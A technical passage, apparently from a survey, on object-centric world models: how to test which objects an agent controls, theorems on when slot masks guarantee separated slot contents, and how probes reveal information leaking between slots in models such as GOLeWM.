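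Their results also show that prediction error and the absolute size of a model's responses can be misleading measures. In 17 of 36 training runs on *Freeway*, the saved version with the lowest prediction error ignored the actions. In a small grid world, adding 30 moving cells that the agent couldn't affect reduced the average difference between predictions for different actions from 1.28 to 0.002, yet the vector left after subtraction still explained 73 per cent of the variation in the agent's movement. A fixed threshold might have classed the agent as uncontrollable, so comparing objects within the same model is safer.

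The proof applies to what the model predicts, so if the model has wrongly learned that the monster responds to the buttons, subtraction will preserve the mistake. Li and colleagues' models also have no slots or object masks, so the resulting vector shows that something responds to the action but not which pixels belong to it.

### Mixing the agent's path with other objects' paths

A simulator allows a more direct check on separation. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded four paths for the agent and four for outside objects in each scene, then rendered all 16 combinations. This let them change the traffic while the agent's car followed the same path, or the reverse.

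The model has one vector for the agent and another for the outside objects. Each vector's score is how much it changes when only the other party's path changes, divided by how much it changes when only its own party's path changes. For example, if the monster's vector moves by 0.5 on average when only the player takes a different path and by 2 when only the monster does, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means perfect separation, and a score above 1 means the vector responds more to the wrong object than to the right one.

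| Ratio (lower is better) | Agent's vector, before | Agent's vector, after | Outside vector, before | Outside vector, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (grid world) | 0.51 | 0.13 | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 30.58 | 10.72 |
| CARLA (driving) | 0.14 | 0.09 | 7.38 | 6.51 |

The figures are for LeWorldModel, an existing world model, before and after Shi and colleagues added a module that separates the two vectors. They trained the module using the objects' true positions and movements, so it isn't fully self-supervised. The module worked well in the grid world, but in both driving simulators, the vector meant for traffic still depended far more on the agent's route than on the traffic, despite this supervision. The view in MetaDrive is centred on the agent's car, which probably contributed to its very high ratio.

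### What can be mistaken for control

A view that follows the agent also affects the variance test. The table gives each object's motion on the screen in pixels, where positive numbers mean motion to the right.

| Situation | Left | Right | No-op | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player in the open | −2 | +2 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Monster walking right | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Crate touching the player's right side | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.89 |
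| Player, with the camera following | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monster, with the camera following | +3 | −1 | +1 | 2.67 |
| Wall, with the camera following | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2.67 |

When the camera keeps the player in the centre of the screen, the test gives the wrong answer for all three objects. The player never moves on the screen, while the motion of the monster and the wall changes with the button pressed. MAOP's perfect result on *Flappy Bird* doesn't rule out this failure, because the view in that game scrolls at a steady speed whether or not the bird flaps, so the pipes have a variance of 0. Measuring motion relative to something fixed in the world corrects the error. Subtracting the wall's motion from the other rows gives −2, +2 and 0 for the player and +1 each time for the monster, as before.

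Pan and colleagues ran into this problem in a driving simulator, where the camera sits on the roof of the agent's car. Steering changes nearly every pixel, so they treat the other vehicles as partly controllable and partly not, and their masks divide those vehicles between the controllable and noncontrollable branches. This is a reasonable description of how the pixels move in this setting, though it would look like a failure with a fixed camera.

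The crate responds to the action only while the player is touching it. If that happens in 10 frames out of 100, its total variance is 8.9, compared with 267 for a player in the open throughout. MAOP's rule would correctly pick out the player, but a rule that accepted any object with nonzero variance would include the crate. Splitting the frames by contact distinguishes the two, since the crate's variance should vanish when the player is elsewhere. Fechner and colleagues raise the same issue for robots. A cup in a robot's gripper depends on the robot's actions but lies outside a mask of the robot, so a correct mask needn't cover everything those actions affect.

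Some objects react to the agent without touching it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the ghosts that chase Pac-Man. A ghost's next step may depend only on where Pac-Man is now, so the current action doesn't affect it. A few steps later, Pac-Man will be somewhere else and the ghost will have turned to follow. A test that looks only one step ahead would not count the ghost as controllable, but it would also miss control that takes longer to appear. A jump in *Monster Kong* affects the player's motion for many frames, and in a game that responds to buttons a frame late, the player's variance one step ahead would be 0.

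It therefore helps to run the test over several horizons, using action sequences that differ only in the first action. The player should respond before the ghost does. It also helps to repeat the test with Pac-Man boxed in by walls. If the ghost stops responding to the buttons when Pac-Man can't move, its earlier response came through Pac-Man's position. Errors build up over long horizons, however. MAOP predicted the player's exact position 99 per cent of the time one step ahead, 81 per cent three steps ahead and 50 per cent six steps ahead.

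Lack of motion is also ambiguous. A monster that is standing still has no variance or motion, just like a wall. The same is true of a crate that nobody pushes in the recordings. More frames will usually show that the monster moves, if the model keeps it in the same slot, but someone has to push the crate to find out whether it can move. "Static" can therefore only mean that an object did not move under the conditions tested.

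### Why random actions help

Suppose an expert is recorded jumping only when a fire is approaching, and the fire moves by −2 pixels after every jump and by 0 after every other action. A model could fit these recordings perfectly by predicting that jumping makes the fire approach. The variance test would then give the fire a score of 1, although the true value is 0.

If a coin toss decides when to jump, the fire approaches just as often without a jump as with one. Any lasting difference between what happens after jumping and after not jumping must then be an effect of the action. Randomised trials in medicine use the same reasoning. Choosing actions at random removes coincidences in the expert's habits, but not real reactions such as a ghost's pursuit, because the ghost follows Pac-Man however Pac-Man's moves are chosen.

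Random play can end the game quickly. Zhu and colleagues used random actions in *Monster Kong*, but had an expert guide the exploration in *Flappy Bird* and the Atari games because purely random players died almost at once. A workable compromise is to let an expert play, replace a fraction of its actions with random ones, and record which ones were random. The test can then use only the moments when the action was random.

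Random actions would also improve the linear probe. A random action doesn't depend on the agent's situation, so the probe can't predict it better than chance from a slot in the frame before the action. The probe would have to compare that slot with the one after the action. The slot for a fire that the player can't affect would then be no help, unless it also contained information about the player.

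### Static objects that affect motion

None of these tests separates a wall from a painted backdrop, since neither moves whatever the agent does. The difference is in what happens to the player. A test for static objects therefore has two parts. The object's own predicted motion should be zero for every action, and removing the object should change the predicted motion of something else. One can measure the second part by averaging over the actions:

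$$I_{j\to i}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a\big\lVert E_i(a;\text{ with }j)-E_i(a;\text{ without }j)\big\rVert^2$$

With a wall on the right, the player's effects are −2, 0 and 0. Without it they are −2, +2 and 0, so the wall's influence is 4/3. The influence should be 0 for a wall on the far side of the level, or for a picture of a wall that the player can walk through. A ladder should change the effect of pressing "up". The pattern of differences across actions indicates what kind of obstacle or aid the object is in the model.

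Zhu and colleagues didn't run this test. Only the change in the total predicted motion is meaningful, so reading just the output of MAOP's network for walls and players can mislead. The wall network could output +1 everywhere while the player's default motion was 1 too low, and every prediction would stay the same.

Removing the wall by setting its mask to zero leaves pixels that belong to no mask. This never happened in training, so the model's prediction there may be arbitrary. It is better to move the weight to the mask for free space, and better still to edit the level itself, run the model on the new frame, and compare its prediction with what the game does when the player walks through the gap.

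## When separate masks guarantee separate representations

Masks and action tests don't directly show what else a slot contains, but under certain conditions, a clean division of the pixels among slots implies that the slots' contents are cleanly divided too. Brady and colleagues worked out such conditions in 2023 for autoencoders, models in which an encoder turns an image into slots and a decoder turns the slots back into the image. Their theorem is about single images, so it doesn't involve actions or motion.

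### Assumptions about the scene

The theorem assumes an imaginary renderer $f$ that draws each image from the true object vectors $z_1,\dots,z_K$, each with $M$ numbers. $f$ is smooth and invertible, so each image corresponds to exactly one set of vectors. The objects' properties may be correlated, as long as every combination remains possible. For example, monsters could appear mostly near ladders.

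The pixels that belong to object $k$ are those that would change if the object's vector changed slightly:

$$I_k(z)=\Big\{\,n:\ \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}(z)\neq 0\,\Big\}$$

The renderer is compositional if no pixel belongs to two objects:

$$I_k(z)\cap I_j(z)=\varnothing\quad\text{whenever } k\neq j$$

This alone doesn't prevent a single vector from describing both the player and the monster. Brady and colleagues rule that out with a second condition, irreducibility. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in a group $S$ with respect to all the numbers in $z$. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can change. An object is irreducible if, however one divides its pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$,

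$$\operatorname{rank}J_{S_1}+\operatorname{rank}J_{S_2}>\operatorname{rank}J_{I_k}$$

Suppose two numbers, the horizontal and vertical position, describe a textured player. The left and right halves of the player can each change in two independent ways, so each half has rank 2. The whole player also has rank 2 because the halves move together. The halves' ranks add up to 4, which is more than the rank of the whole, so this division satisfies the condition. If one vector instead held the horizontal positions of the player and the monster, each figure's pixels would have rank 1 and the two together would have rank 2. The separate ranks would then add up to exactly the combined rank, which makes this "object" reducible.

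Parts of an object can still vary on their own. If the player's hat can change colour, the hat has rank 3, the body has rank 2 and the whole player has rank 3. The ranks of the two parts add up to 5, which is more than the whole player's 3. The hat and the body belong together because they share a position.

### The theorem and its proof

Slot identifiability is the formal name for the separation of content defined earlier, $\hat z_j=h_k(z_k)$. Brady and colleagues proved that a model achieves it if the renderer is compositional and irreducible and the model meets two conditions:

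1. The encoder $\hat g$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
2. That inverse, the decoder $\hat f$, is compositional.

The first condition requires accurate reconstruction and slots with exactly as many numbers as the true vectors.

The proof compares the ranks of groups of pixels. The true vectors and the slots describe the same images, and an invertible function connects them, so any group of pixels has the same rank under the renderer as under the decoder. Pixels drawn by one slot have a rank of at most $M$, since only $M$ numbers affect them. When different slots draw two groups of pixels, the rank of the combined group is the sum of their ranks. All of an object's pixels together have a rank of exactly $M$, or the object's properties could not all be recovered from the image.

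Now suppose, for contradiction, that slot 1 draws pixels from both the player and the monster, and that $M$ is 2.

- If slot 1 draws the whole player and some of the monster, those pixels have a rank of at least 2 + 1 = 3 under the renderer. But the decoder draws them all from two numbers, so their rank can't exceed 2.
- If slot 1 draws only part of the player, other slots draw the rest. Under the decoder, the ranks of the two parts must add up to the rank of the whole player, which is 2. Irreducibility requires them to add up to more than 2.

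Both cases are impossible, so each slot draws pixels from only one object. Because there are as many slots as objects, a counting argument shows that only one slot draws each object.

So far the proof has only divided up the pixels. To get from pixels to contents, suppose that slot 2 draws the monster but also changes when the player moves. The monster's pixels don't depend on the player, so the chain rule gives

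$$0=\frac{\partial \hat f_{\text{monster}}}{\partial \hat z_2}\;\frac{\partial \hat z_2}{\partial z_{\text{player}}}$$

The first factor has $M$ independent columns, so any change to the slot's numbers alters the monster's pixels. The product can therefore be zero only if the second factor is zero, which means slot 2 can't depend on the player. This step works only if the decoder uses every number in the slot.

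### Perfect masks with a leaking slot

A small example shows what happens when the decoder ignores part of a slot. Let object A have a single property $a$ and object B a single property $b$, such as their horizontal positions. The encoder stores

$$\hat z_1=(a,\,b),\qquad \hat z_2=b$$

The decoder draws A from the first number in slot 1 and B from slot 2. With A at 10 and B at 30, the slots are (10, 30) and 30. If B moves to 31, slot 1 becomes (10, 31), but A's mask and picture stay the same. The masks and reconstruction are perfect, even though slot 1 also contains B's position.

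The decoder is still compositional, because each pixel depends on at most one slot, but it is not invertible. The scene has two numbers and the slots have three, so the encoder can only produce triples in which the last two numbers match. If slot 2 holds 30, the decoder draws the same picture whether slot 1 holds (10, 30) or (10, 99), so the slots can't be recovered from the picture. In the last step of the proof, the derivative of A's pixels with respect to slot 1 now has a column of zeros, so $b$ can vary without affecting those pixels.

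A world model's predictor could use the extra number in slot 1, B's position, to predict A's motion, even though the decoder never uses it.

Slots in real models nearly always have room for this. GOLeWM's four slots contain 512 numbers in total, but five numbers are enough to give the pusher's position and the block's position and angle in PushT. The slots may need some of the other numbers to represent appearance, but the architecture doesn't reserve any for that purpose.

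### Derivatives instead of mask weights

Mask weights don't directly test whether a decoder is compositional, because the definition concerns how pixels respond to changes in the slots. Brady and colleagues measure this with the compositional contrast:

$$C_{\text{comp}}(\hat f,\hat z)=\sum_{n}\sum_{k<j}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_k}\right\rVert\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_j}\right\rVert$$

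The contrast multiplies each pixel's sensitivities to every pair of slots and adds up the products. A pixel with sensitivities of 2, 0 and 0 to three slots contributes 0, while one with sensitivities of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 contributes 1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.25. The contrast is zero for every input only if the decoder is compositional.

Mask weights can give a different answer. Suppose two slots propose colours $c_1$ and $c_2$ for a pixel, and a softmax of their scores $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives slot 1 a weight of $\alpha$. The final colour is $\alpha c_1+(1-\alpha)c_2$, and a small change $\mathrm{d}\hat z_2$ to slot 2 alters it by

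$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{d}c_2+\alpha(1-\alpha)(c_2-c_1)\,\mathrm{d}m_2$$

If slot 1 predicts white (1), slot 2 predicts black (0) and slot 1's weight $\alpha$ is 0.9, raising slot 2's score darkens the pixel at a rate of 0.09. A picture showing only the strongest mask at each pixel would assign this pixel entirely to slot 1. At a weight of 0.999 the rate falls to about 0.001, but it isn't zero, because a softmax weight never quite reaches 1.

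Masks can also look badly mixed at a pixel that adds nothing to the contrast. If both slots always propose black for a background pixel, its colour doesn't depend on either slot, whatever their weights. This supports the earlier suggestion that masks bleeding into a plain background may be harmless.

The contrast can also miss leaked information, because it tests only the second of the theorem's two conditions on the model. In the example with objects A and B, it is exactly zero because the decoder ignores the leaked number.

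The contrast also needs adjusting before it can be used to compare models. Shrinking all the derivatives shrinks the contrast without separating anything, so for image models Brady and colleagues divide each pixel's sensitivities by their average across slots. They also give more weight to pixels with larger sensitivities, since otherwise a black background pixel would count as much as one on an object. Training directly on the contrast takes a lot of computation for images because it requires derivatives of derivatives.

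### Experiments with spare capacity

Brady and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data that met its assumptions. The data had two, three or five objects with three numbers each, and the same small network turned each object's numbers into 20 outputs. They trained 180 models to minimise reconstruction error and the contrast, varying the weight on the contrast. They scored each model by how well each object could be predicted from its best-matching slot, minus how well that slot predicted any other object. Models that reduced both the reconstruction error and the contrast scored highly, and models that failed to reduce the contrast scored lower.

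They then trained MONet, Slot Attention and an additive autoencoder, which decodes each slot separately and adds up the masked results. The images contained two to four simple shapes, each described by its size, colour, shape and two coordinates. Every model had four slots, each with 16 numbers to store these five properties.

Scores again tended to rise as reconstruction error and contrast fell, even though the models had too many numbers for the theorem to apply. The contrast also fell during training in all three kinds of model, although none was explicitly trained to reduce it. But in all three, a slot could also be used to predict properties of a second object, even in models whose slots captured their own objects well. Reconstruction error and contrast were less closely related to this leakage than to how well slots matched their own objects. Brady and colleagues suggest that the models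 used their spare capacity to store information about additional objects, which the decoder presumably did not use.

That explanation fits the example of objects A and B, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Every slot was the same size, so the experiment didn't compare them with slots that had no spare capacity. The shapes also sometimes overlapped, which violates the assumption that each pixel belongs to one object.

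In a later paper, *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) varied the pressure on capacity by training transformer autoencoders with two optional penalties. The capacity penalty discourages the model from storing information in any of a slot's numbers unless reconstruction needs it. The interaction penalty discourages the decoder from attending to several slots for the same pixel.

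They used two scores based on the decoder's derivatives. J-ARI assigns each pixel to the slot that affects it most, then compares the grouping with the labels using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The Jacobian interaction score (JIS) is roughly the most influential slot's share of the total effect on a pixel, averaged over pixels. Both scores are percentages. Unlike Sprites, CLEVR6 has shadows and reflections.

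| Encoder and decoder | Penalties | Sprites J-ARI | Sprites JIS | CLEVR6 J-ARI | CLEVR6 JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, separate decoding of slots | None | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer | None | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, transformer | None | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, transformer | Interaction | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
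| Transformer, transformer | Capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, transformer | Both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

On CLEVR6, Slot Attention with a transformer decoder scored almost as high on J-ARI as the version that decodes slots separately. But its JIS was 63.1, which means that slots other than the leading one still had a large influence on many pixels. A picture that colours each pixel by its leading slot would not show this influence.

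The capacity penalty made the largest difference. On its own, it raised JIS from 54.8 to 80.3 on CLEVR6, while the interaction penalty on its own didn't help there. This supports the theorem's emphasis on limited capacity, but both scores come from the decoder's derivatives, so they can't detect information that the decoder ignores. The paper also reports trying the 2023 score, which is meant to detect such information, but the results on CLEVR6 were inconsistent. It tentatively attributes this to an unstable procedure for matching slots to objects.

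*Slot-RAE* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a model built on pretrained image features. Slots of 256 numbers gave slightly but consistently better mBO than larger slots of up to 768 numbers, though the 768-number slots gave the best reconstructions. The paper attributes the better masks to a tighter bottleneck that stops the model from spreading the same features over several slots. But mBO doesn't measure whether the smaller slots leaked less.

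### Objects that overlap, hide or reflect each other

The 2023 theorem requires each pixel to depend on at most one object, which excludes much of what happens in ordinary scenes. Reflections, translucent objects, and borders where one object covers another all make a pixel depend on two objects. Researchers have since relaxed this condition in several ways.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow objects to affect the same pixel as long as their contributions simply add up:

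$$f(z)=\sum_k f^{(k)}(z_k)$$

Masks can overlap even when each slot represents only one object. For example, two lamps might slide along a rail and light the same wall. Every pixel on the wall may depend on both lamps, so the scene isn't compositional, but each pixel's brightness is the sum of the two lamps' contributions. If a model with an additive decoder reconstructs such scenes exactly, the theorem can still guarantee one slot per lamp.

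The guarantee requires each contribution to be sufficiently nonlinear. If the lamps stood still and brightness rose in proportion to each lamp's power, a model could store the sum of the two powers in one slot and the difference in the other. An additive decoder could still reconstruct every image, but neither slot would describe a single lamp. Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the slots have the right total number of dimensions, so their result doesn't rule out the leak in the example with A and B.

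The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the decoders that most object-centric models use. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that a softmax makes each mask depend on every slot, so the masked pictures are no longer independent contributions. Even the "additive autoencoder" from the 2023 experiments doesn't meet their definition of additive.

*Interaction Asymmetry* goes further and allows objects to interact, provided that parts of different objects interact in simpler ways than parts of the same object. The renderer can then have the form

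$$f(z)=\sum_k f^{(k)}(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha$$

where the second sum contains products of properties from different objects, with at most $n$ factors. For $n=2$, a pixel's brightness could include the power of a lamp multiplied by the reflectivity of a box. The proofs cover $n$ = 0, 1 and 2. The first case reproduces the 2023 theorem, and the second covers additive renderers.

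Some overlap between masks can be a sign that a model has captured a real interaction between objects. On CLEVR6, the model that decoded slots separately had a nearly perfect JIS but failed to draw reflections between objects. The transformer with both penalties drew the reflections but had a lower JIS.

Occlusion is harder because when the player walks in front of the monster, the player's position switches a pixel from one colour to another, and such a switch isn't generally a product of two or three properties. If the player hides the monster completely, the image no longer determines where the monster is, so invertibility fails as well. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) makes assumptions about how the slots are distributed instead of restricting the decoder. *Identifiable Object Representations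 under Spatial Ambiguities* (Kori, Toni and Glocker, 2025) combines slots from several views of a scene. Its guarantee covers ambiguities caused by occlusion, since a monster hidden from one camera may be visible to another.

A world model with one camera has to rely on memory instead, and these theorems about images don't guarantee that a slot will keep representing the same object. Paudel and colleagues describe occlusion as an open problem for object-centric video models, citing VideoSAUR, an earlier model whose slots switched to other objects in longer videos with occlusions.

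### New combinations of objects

Training data rarely contain every combination of objects and positions. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) restates the original theorem for data that cover only some combinations, and treats the remaining combinations as a separate problem. If the player and the monster never stood on the same ladder during training, separate slots in the training scenes don't guarantee separate slots in a scene where they share a ladder.

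The difficulty lies mostly in the encoder. A decoder that draws each object separately can draw the player and the monster on the same ladder even if it has never done so. But training teaches the encoder to invert the decoder only on images like those it was trained on, and on other images it can produce arbitrary slots. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to prevent because, while the constraint a decoder needs has a simple form that doesn't depend on the data, the matching constraint on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including unobserved ones.

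In experiments on photorealistic synthetic images, models that used only an encoder often failed on new combinations unless they had large-scale pretraining. Two decoder-based methods helped without extra data. One searches for the slots that make the decoder reproduce the new image, and the other uses the decoder to generate new combinations and trains the encoder on them. Inspectors should therefore include unfamiliar combinations in their sample and check the reconstructions as well as the masks. If the decoder can generate the new scene but the reconstruction is wrong, the encoder has probably produced the wrong slots.

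The theory does not cover some of the models discussed earlier. GOLeWM has no decoder, so nothing in it can be compositional in the required sense. DINOSAUR's decoder reconstructs pretrained features instead of pixels. Even if each pixel belonged to only one object, a feature at the player's location could change when the monster moved, so storing information about the monster in the player's slot could improve reconstruction.

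## What can be read out of each slot

Probes can test what a slot contains even in a model like GOLeWM, which has no decoder. A probe can predict each object's position as well as the agent's action. Comparing probe scores across slots helps show whether a slot with a tidy mask also carries information about something else.

### From slots to a table of scores

A researcher runs the frozen model on frames for which a simulator supplies the true object positions. For each pair of slot and object, the researcher trains a separate probe to predict the object's position from the slot, using some of the frames for training and the rest for scoring. The scores form a table with a row for each slot and a column for each object. In a scene with a player and a monster, the player's slot should score high for the player and low for the monster if the slots separate the objects.

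The table only makes sense if each row keeps referring to the same object. GOLeWM's slots tend to keep their roles because, like those of Klepach and colleagues, they start from fixed learned vectors. If slots start from random vectors, the researcher has to match them to objects in every frame. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, used both mask matching, which pairs the slots and objects whose masks are most alike, and loss matching, which chooses the pairing that gives the probe the lowest total error. Mask matching is safer for detecting leakage because it doesn't choose the pairing that makes the probe look best. Chatzisavvas and colleagues also match by masks and discard pairs with an IoU below 0.1. They report the share of objects that remain. Otherwise, readers could mistake a high score on a few easy objects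 for a high score on all of them.

Dittadi and colleagues trained one probe, shared by all slots, to predict the properties of the object matched to each slot. This is enough to test whether slots describe their own objects. Detecting leakage also requires probing each slot for the properties of other objects.

A probe can score well by memorising if neighbouring frames appear in both the training and test sets. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids this by splitting the data by whole episodes, with 80 per cent for training and the rest for testing.

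### Accuracy, modularity and compactness

In *Slot Contrastive Networks*, Racah and Chandar (2020) proposed three scores that summarise how slots represent objects. For slot accuracy, they join all the slots into one vector, train linear probes to predict each object's coordinates, and report $R^2$, the share of variation that the probes explain. This measures whether the slots together contain the objects' positions, but not how those positions are distributed among the slots.

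The other two scores use the probes' weights. Let $R_{ij}$ be the average absolute weight that the probes for object $i$ give to the numbers in slot $j$, scaled so that each object's row adds up to one. With $P$ objects and $K$ slots, compactness is one minus the entropy of each row, averaged over objects:

$$\text{compactness}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i}\Big(1+\sum_{j}R_{ij}\log_K R_{ij}\Big)$$

It is 1 if the probes for each object rely on a single slot. Modularity applies the same calculation to the columns, after rescaling each column to add up to one:

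$$\text{modularity}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\Big(1+\sum_{i}\tilde R_{ij}\log_P \tilde R_{ij}\Big),\qquad \tilde R_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}R_{i'j}}$$

It is 1 if each slot matters for only one object. Here is an example with two slots:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | One minus row entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Monster | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| One minus column entropy | 0.11 | 0.41 | |

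Compactness is 0.28, the average of 0.53 and 0.03, and modularity is 0.26, the average of 0.11 and 0.41. Both scores are strict, and even the player's row, which has 90 per cent of its weight on one slot, only reaches 0.53.

Racah and Chandar's model learns slots from Atari games by recognising the same slot in consecutive frames and distinguishing it from the other slots. They compared it with C-SWM, a world model that predicts each slot's next state, and with two reference models, an untrained network and one with labels specifying which object's position each slot should report.

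| Average over Atari games | Untrained | Slot Contrastive Networks | C-SWM | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot accuracy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Modularity | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.198 |
| Compactness | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.304 | 0.266 |

Racah and Chandar found that their slots contained more information about the objects than an untrained network's did, but that this information was hardly divided among the slots. They suggest that the slots may have focused on different parts of the same object. Removing the loss meant to make the slots differ lowered modularity only slightly, from 0.0045 to 0.0041.

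The labelled model's modularity of 0.198 is harder to interpret. Its training rewarded accurate information about each object in that object's slot but didn't penalise information about other objects there, so leakage could explain the low score. The score could also be low because of how it uses the probe's weights. If one slot's numbers were 1,000 times smaller, an ordinary linear probe would need weights 1,000 times larger to use them, and the slot would look more important without containing any more information.

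The weights can also hide leakage. In the earlier theoretical example, slot 1 held the positions of both A and B, while slot 2 held B's position again. A probe given both slots could read B's position entirely from slot 2, giving a perfect modularity of 1. A separate probe on slot 1 would recover B's position from that slot too.

### How GOLeWM learns and plans

Donninelli and Panizon trained separate probes on each slot of GOLeWM, a model designed to learn objects and their dynamics together, directly from pixels. A small convolutional network extracts features from each frame, Slot Attention groups these features into slots, and two branches make predictions from the same slots.

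The global branch combines the slots into a vector of 192 numbers for the whole scene and predicts the next vector from up to three earlier ones and the actions. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every frame the same vector, so a loss called SIGReg pushes the scene vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

The slot branch predicts the next set of slots. Its predictor lets slots exchange information, so the prediction for the pusher can draw on the block's slot. Donninelli and Panizon multiply the training signal from this branch to the encoder by 0.1.

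A further loss, content contrast, encourages each slot to pick out similar-looking content in every frame. It compares image features averaged under the slots' attention masks, not the slot vectors. It therefore acts on where a slot attends, without directly penalising a slot for storing information about another object. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{global}}+w\,\big(\mathcal L_{\text{slot}}+0.002\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}\big)$$

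where $w$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of training.

To plan, GOLeWM encodes the current frame and an image of the goal. It then tries out 300 sequences of actions in its slot predictor, draws new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It looks for the lowest value of

$$J=\big\lVert \hat S_{\text{end}}-S_{\text{goal}}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat S_{\text{end}}$ contains all the predicted slots at the end of the sequence and $S_{\text{goal}}$ those of the goal image.

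| Planning success, per cent | PushT | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 96.1 | 92.9 |
| GOLeWM, planning with the scene vector | 88.1 | 83.1 |
| Slot model trained by reconstructing images | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| LeWorldModel (one vector per scene) | 84.7 | 79.8 |

The slots were useful for planning, but planning doesn't require one object per slot. The cost $J$ sums the differences over all the slots, so a slot could hold both objects and still guide the planner, provided it stored them consistently.

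### GOLeWM's masks and probes compared

Donninelli and Panizon trained GOLeWM three times on each task and compared the attention masks on the same frames. On PushT, every run had a slot that highlighted the pusher. The masks for the block varied more, with some covering a small patch and others covering more of its shape. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, all three runs highlighted the cube but differed in how they covered the gripper, arm and background.

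The PushT probes used 4,000 frames sampled from the model's training data, 2,800 for training and 1,200 for testing. The split was by frame, so frames from one episode could appear in both sets. The table gives the results for the second run. The scores are Pearson correlations between the predicted and true values, averaged over the horizontal and vertical coordinates for positions. The last column gives each slot's share of the total variance, a measure of how much its numbers change from frame to frame.

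| Slot, by what its mask highlights | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 0: background | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.397 | under 0.01% |
| Slot 1: pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 | 35% |
| Slot 2: part of the block | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.677 | 4% |
| Slot 3: block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 | 61% |
| All four together | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.939 | 100% |

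In this run, the masks correctly showed where to find the best information about each object. They were much less reliable for judging what a slot leaves out, since the pusher's slot also predicted the block's position with a correlation of 0.873.

Correlations this high can make two slots seem more alike than they are. The pusher's slot gives only a rough estimate of the block's position. Its correlation of 0.873 corresponds to 76 per cent of the variation, which leaves a typical error of about half the position's standard deviation. The block's own slot gives the position almost exactly, with a typical error of about 4 per cent of that standard deviation.

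The background slot's score for the block is slightly higher still, at 0.884, although its numbers hardly change. This is possible because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a number rises by a millionth whenever the block moves one pixel to the right, a probe can multiply it by a million. One likely source of these changes is the object-shaped holes in the background mask. As the holes move, the slot averages a slightly different set of features.

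The background slot probably matters little to the planner, because it contributes under 0.01 per cent of the variance and so should have a similarly small effect on the typical distance $J$. A probe score alone would not show this. GOLeWM's slots concentrate their variance in the equivalent of about 11 of 512 directions, compared with 82 of 192 for the scene vector, whose variance SIGReg is designed to spread out.

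### Planning with less distinct masks

Donninelli and Panizon also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Without content contrast, the PushT masks in their example overlapped more and separated the objects less clearly from the background. Planning success was 97.0 per cent without it, compared with 98.3 per cent for the full model.

They trained each variant once and tested it on 300 episodes, so the difference is four episodes. The three runs of the full model ranged from 93.3 to 98.3 per cent, so a gap of 1.3 points could easily come from the random seed. Removing the global predictor reduced success to 56.0 per cent and removing SIGReg reduced it to 1.3 per cent, and these drops are too large to attribute to the seed.

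This shows that planning on this task can work well without clean masks. It doesn't show that the slots stayed separate without them, because the published probe results cover only the full model. The slots' contents could have become more mixed without hurting a planner that compares all the slots at once.

### Leakage or correlation

On PushT, the pusher has to touch the block to move it, so the two are often close together. Suppose the pusher's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 100 pixels, and the block's distance to its left or right varies independently with a standard deviation of 56 pixels. The correlation between their positions is then

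$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+56^2}}\approx 0.87$$

A slot containing only the pusher's position would score 0.87 for the block in this case, without any leakage.

Standard measures of disentanglement often ignore this problem. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, built artificial representations in which each variable depended on exactly one property. When the properties were strongly correlated, several common scores, including a version of modularity, still didn't reach their maximum. They propose a different condition, which for the pusher's slot is

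$$I(\text{slot};\ \text{block}\mid\text{pusher})=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. The condition allows the slot to contain some information about the block, but no more than the pusher's true state does. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) argues for the same standard, because fully independent slots cannot properly describe correlated objects.

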